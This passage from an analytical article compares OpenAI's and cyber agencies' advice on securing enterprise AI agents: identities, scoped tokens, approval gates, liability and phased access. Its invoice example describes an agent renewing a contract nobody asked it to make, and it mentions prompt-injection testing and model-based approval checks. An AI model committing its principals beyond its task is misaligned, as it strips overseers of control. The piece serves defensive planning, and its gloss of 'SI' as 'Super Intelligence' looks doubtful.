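Like the agencies, OpenAI wants agents to have identities separate from those of employees. It defines an agent's identity by a combination of facts, including the agent's software, the running program doing the work and the current task. When an employee makes a request, the company's system creates a task, often as a token that is tied to both the employee and the running agent and can include the work's purpose and scope. The agent then exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each limited to one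 service and action.

This lets the company refuse a task before the agent has any credential it could misuse. But writing "process approved invoices" in a token doesn't enforce that purpose unless the payment service can check it.

OpenAI suggests three measures of how dangerous an agent is. The "reachable surface" is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The "effective blast radius" is the harm that remains possible once controls are in force. The "maximum completed effect" is the worst outcome the agent can produce before an independent decision is required. For a coding agent that can propose a change but not merge it, this might be a harmful draft that wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't reach the live system.

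An approval step doesn't always limit an agent's effect as much as it seems to. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. If a person approves each reply, the agent can't send a bad one by itself, but it has still read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them in another way.

The measure is most useful for limits that look safe when each action is considered alone. The earlier invoice agent has a ceiling of £2,000 per payment, but its maximum completed effect is £1.2 million because it can keep paying until its token expires. Capping the agent's total at £10,000 a day would reduce that maximum to £10,000.

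A company will underestimate the harm its agents can cause if it counts an employee's decision as independent when the employee was following an agent's advice. The agent at Meta posted a wrong answer on a forum, and an employee who followed it made the change that exposed the data. If that employee's decision counts as independent, the agent could do no more than post a wrong answer by this measure.

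### A payment the agent may make and a contract it may not

OpenAI illustrates the difference between access and authority with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep invoice processing running. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, but renewing means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

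OpenAI contrasts the agent with an employee, who would recognise a renewal as a new commitment and ask someone, and with conventional software, which would stop because a renewal doesn't match its rules. The agent may reason that renewing helps with its task and go ahead.

A spending limit can't solve this, because the first payment may be a small part of the commitment. If the subscription costs £150 a month with a minimum term of three years, the first payment is within a payment service's £2,000 limit, but the company has committed to paying £5,400.

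OpenAI advises companies to limit the agent's authority to the task and require independent approval for new commitments. The payment service could enforce much of this by accepting only payments that match both an invoice and an order that a person has approved. The renewal has no such order, so the service would hold the payment. This works only if the agent can't create and approve orders itself. The agent could also commit the company without paying anything, such as by accepting the terms of a free trial that later turns into a paid contract. The payment service wouldn't detect that, so the company would also have to restrict where the agent can accept terms.

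### Where the two sets of advice differ

| Question | The six agencies | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Should every employee have an acting agent now? | Only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | No general limit on tasks, but a clearly defined purpose while confidence is still developing |
| What needs approval? | High-impact actions, by a person | Sending funds, changing records or contacting customers, by an independent check |
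| Who answers for harm? | Whoever the organisation's policies name | The person or organisation that deployed the agent |
| How may access widen? | In phases, with continuous evaluation and a way back | After a documented review of what could go wrong |

Neither document directly addresses whether every employee should have an agent. The agencies would restrict the kinds of task agents are given, while OpenAI would restrict the actions they can complete. OpenAI's approach is more precise, because a harmless task can still go badly wrong if the agent has broad permissions. For example, an agent assigned only to summarise email can delete the mailbox if its token allows deletion.

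But OpenAI's approach requires working limits at every service the agent can reach. Many services offer only coarse scopes, and many companies have old systems that can't distinguish an agent from its operator. A company can't cap the effect of an agent's mistakes there, so it would do better to follow the agencies and keep the agent away. It could still use agents more freely where the limits work.

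OpenAI and the cyber agencies also have opposing incentives. OpenAI earns money when companies deploy agents, whereas the agencies get blamed for breaches but rarely for work that companies could have automated and didn't. Each side's advice is most credible where it goes against its own interest, as when OpenAI tells customers to require a new review before they give an agent more reach.

OpenAI and the agencies also differ on what counts as approval. OpenAI's "independent check" can be a person or a fixed rule, such as one that lets routine invoices through and stops everything else. But OpenAI treats a language model's review of an action as advisory, and says it should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. The agencies would accept the approval of several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and add a person only when the stakes are high.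 OpenAI's position is stronger, because several agents built on the same model can all miss the same problem.

OpenAI holds the person or organisation that deploys an agent responsible for any harm it causes. That suits OpenAI, which supplies agents and has an interest in not paying for its customers' accidents. But it accepts that a supplier that runs the agent takes on more of the responsibility for securing the service and keeping customers' data separate, and that one that stores customers' credentials must protect them. Under that rule, Salesloft would have been responsible for protecting the Drift tokens, and its customers for how much access each token gave.

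The agencies tell organisations to settle in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. A company's policy can name the manager who answers for an agent, but contracts and the law determine what the company owes an injured customer. Neither document explains how to divide the blame between an employee who gave a vague instruction, a manager who approved the agent's access and a security team that set the maximum permissions. OpenAI's requirement that each deployment have a named owner helps, but the obvious owner of a personal agent is the employee, who probably had no say in how it works.

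### How much evidence is enough to widen access

Both documents recommend starting with narrow access and widening it as evidence accumulates. The agencies call this "graduated autonomy" and recommend reducing an agent's access after failures. OpenAI describes an "expansion gate" in which, before an agent gets more reach, the company writes down how it could fail or be abused, what could influence its decisions, and which of its actions need approval. The company should also rehearse its response to a compromised tool and an attempted data transfer before giving agents broad autonomy.

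Neither says how much evidence is enough, and a pilot with no harmful actions is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a company's agents complete 3,000 tasks without a harmful action. If the true rate were one harmful action per 1,000 tasks, there would still be about a 5% chance of that result, so the company can't confidently rule out that rate. If it then gave agents to 10,000 employees and each agent did ten tasks a day, that rate would mean 100 harmful actions a day.

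A pilot also provides little evidence about attacks, since outsiders may not have noticed the agents yet. OpenAI therefore recommends testing with malicious instructions planted in documents the agent retrieves. The tests should check whether the harm was prevented, and whether staff could stop the agent and revoke its access. It makes sense to widen access one action at a time. If an agent has drafted supplier emails for a month without trouble, that is some evidence for letting it send them, but almost none for letting it change bank details.

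### Whether strict limits push staff to unapproved tools

The main practical argument against the agencies' limit is that employees will evade it. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can discourage adoption or push users towards "less governed alternatives". If that's right, employees who are banned from using a monitored agent for sensitive tasks might turn to one the security team doesn't know about.

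OpenAI offers no evidence for this argument and benefits if companies believe it. The agencies don't address it. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work passwords, but it provides no count and doesn't say whether strict rules are the cause. It makes a similar point about consumers, saying it expects them to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

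There is some support for this elsewhere. The Canadian healthcare manager who knowingly took a risk by uploading company information to an AI app is only one example. Claude Code's users provide better evidence about behaviour, since many of their sessions run with the approval prompts switched off. But those programmers loosened the settings of a tool they already had, which is easier than finding another tool and hiding it from an employer.

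Whether this argument works depends on how many employees a ban would drive to unapproved agents. Suppose an unapproved agent is ten times as likely to cause harm as an approved one. If a company gives all 10,000 employees an approved agent, the expected harm equals that of 1,000 unapproved agents, so a ban would do more harm than good only if it drove more than one employee in ten to an unapproved agent. This assumes that nobody uses an unapproved agent when an approved one is available. Employees who would use one under either policy don't count towards the one in ten. If unapproved agents were only twice as likely to cause harm, the ban would have to drive more than half of employees to them.

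A company could estimate the share by comparing departments. Its login service can list the outside programs employees have connected to their work accounts, so a security team could count these connections in one department before and after tightening its rules, then compare the change with that in a department whose rules did not change. The count would miss anyone who copies text to an agent on a personal phone.

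Even if the effect is large, it wouldn't by itself justify giving agents broad permissions. People turn to other tools when the approved one can't do the job or when getting permission takes too long. A company can instead answer access requests within the hour, or offer an approved agent that does a few popular tasks well. OpenAI suggests that when a control blocks a task, the people who run the agent should be able to see which control blocked it and what evidence would justify an exception.

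### What is binding, and where NIST's work stands

None of this advice is binding, though a customer can make any of the recommendations binding by writing it into a contract. The agencies use strong language, such as "mandatory human approval" and "essential prerequisites", but only in recommendations. In their disclaimer, they describe the material as general and not legal advice, and accept no liability for losses. OpenAI publishes its guide as a supplier. Laws on company accounts or health information still apply when an agent does the work.

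NIST's work on agents is voluntary too, and at an early stage. Its cyber security centre, the NCCoE, demonstrates how to apply existing standards. In February 2026 the centre proposed a project on agents in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

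The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk on 10 November, which described the demonstration project as "planned". In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still called it a "potential" project. (The page uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) The centre had released a summary of the responses and was taking further comments on a rolling basis, but it had not yet produced a draft project description.

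NIST has published advice in smaller pieces. The August post, which draws on those responses, recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. It warns against permanent keys, broad access and agents that run under an employee's local account. If an agent must run on an employee's computer, the post suggests confining it to a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what its commands can reach. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October.

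In September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. This is the most finished guidance, though it isn't specifically about agents. These are probably the guidelines the August post recommended in draft, and they would be relevant to a company whose supplier holds tokens the way Salesloft did.
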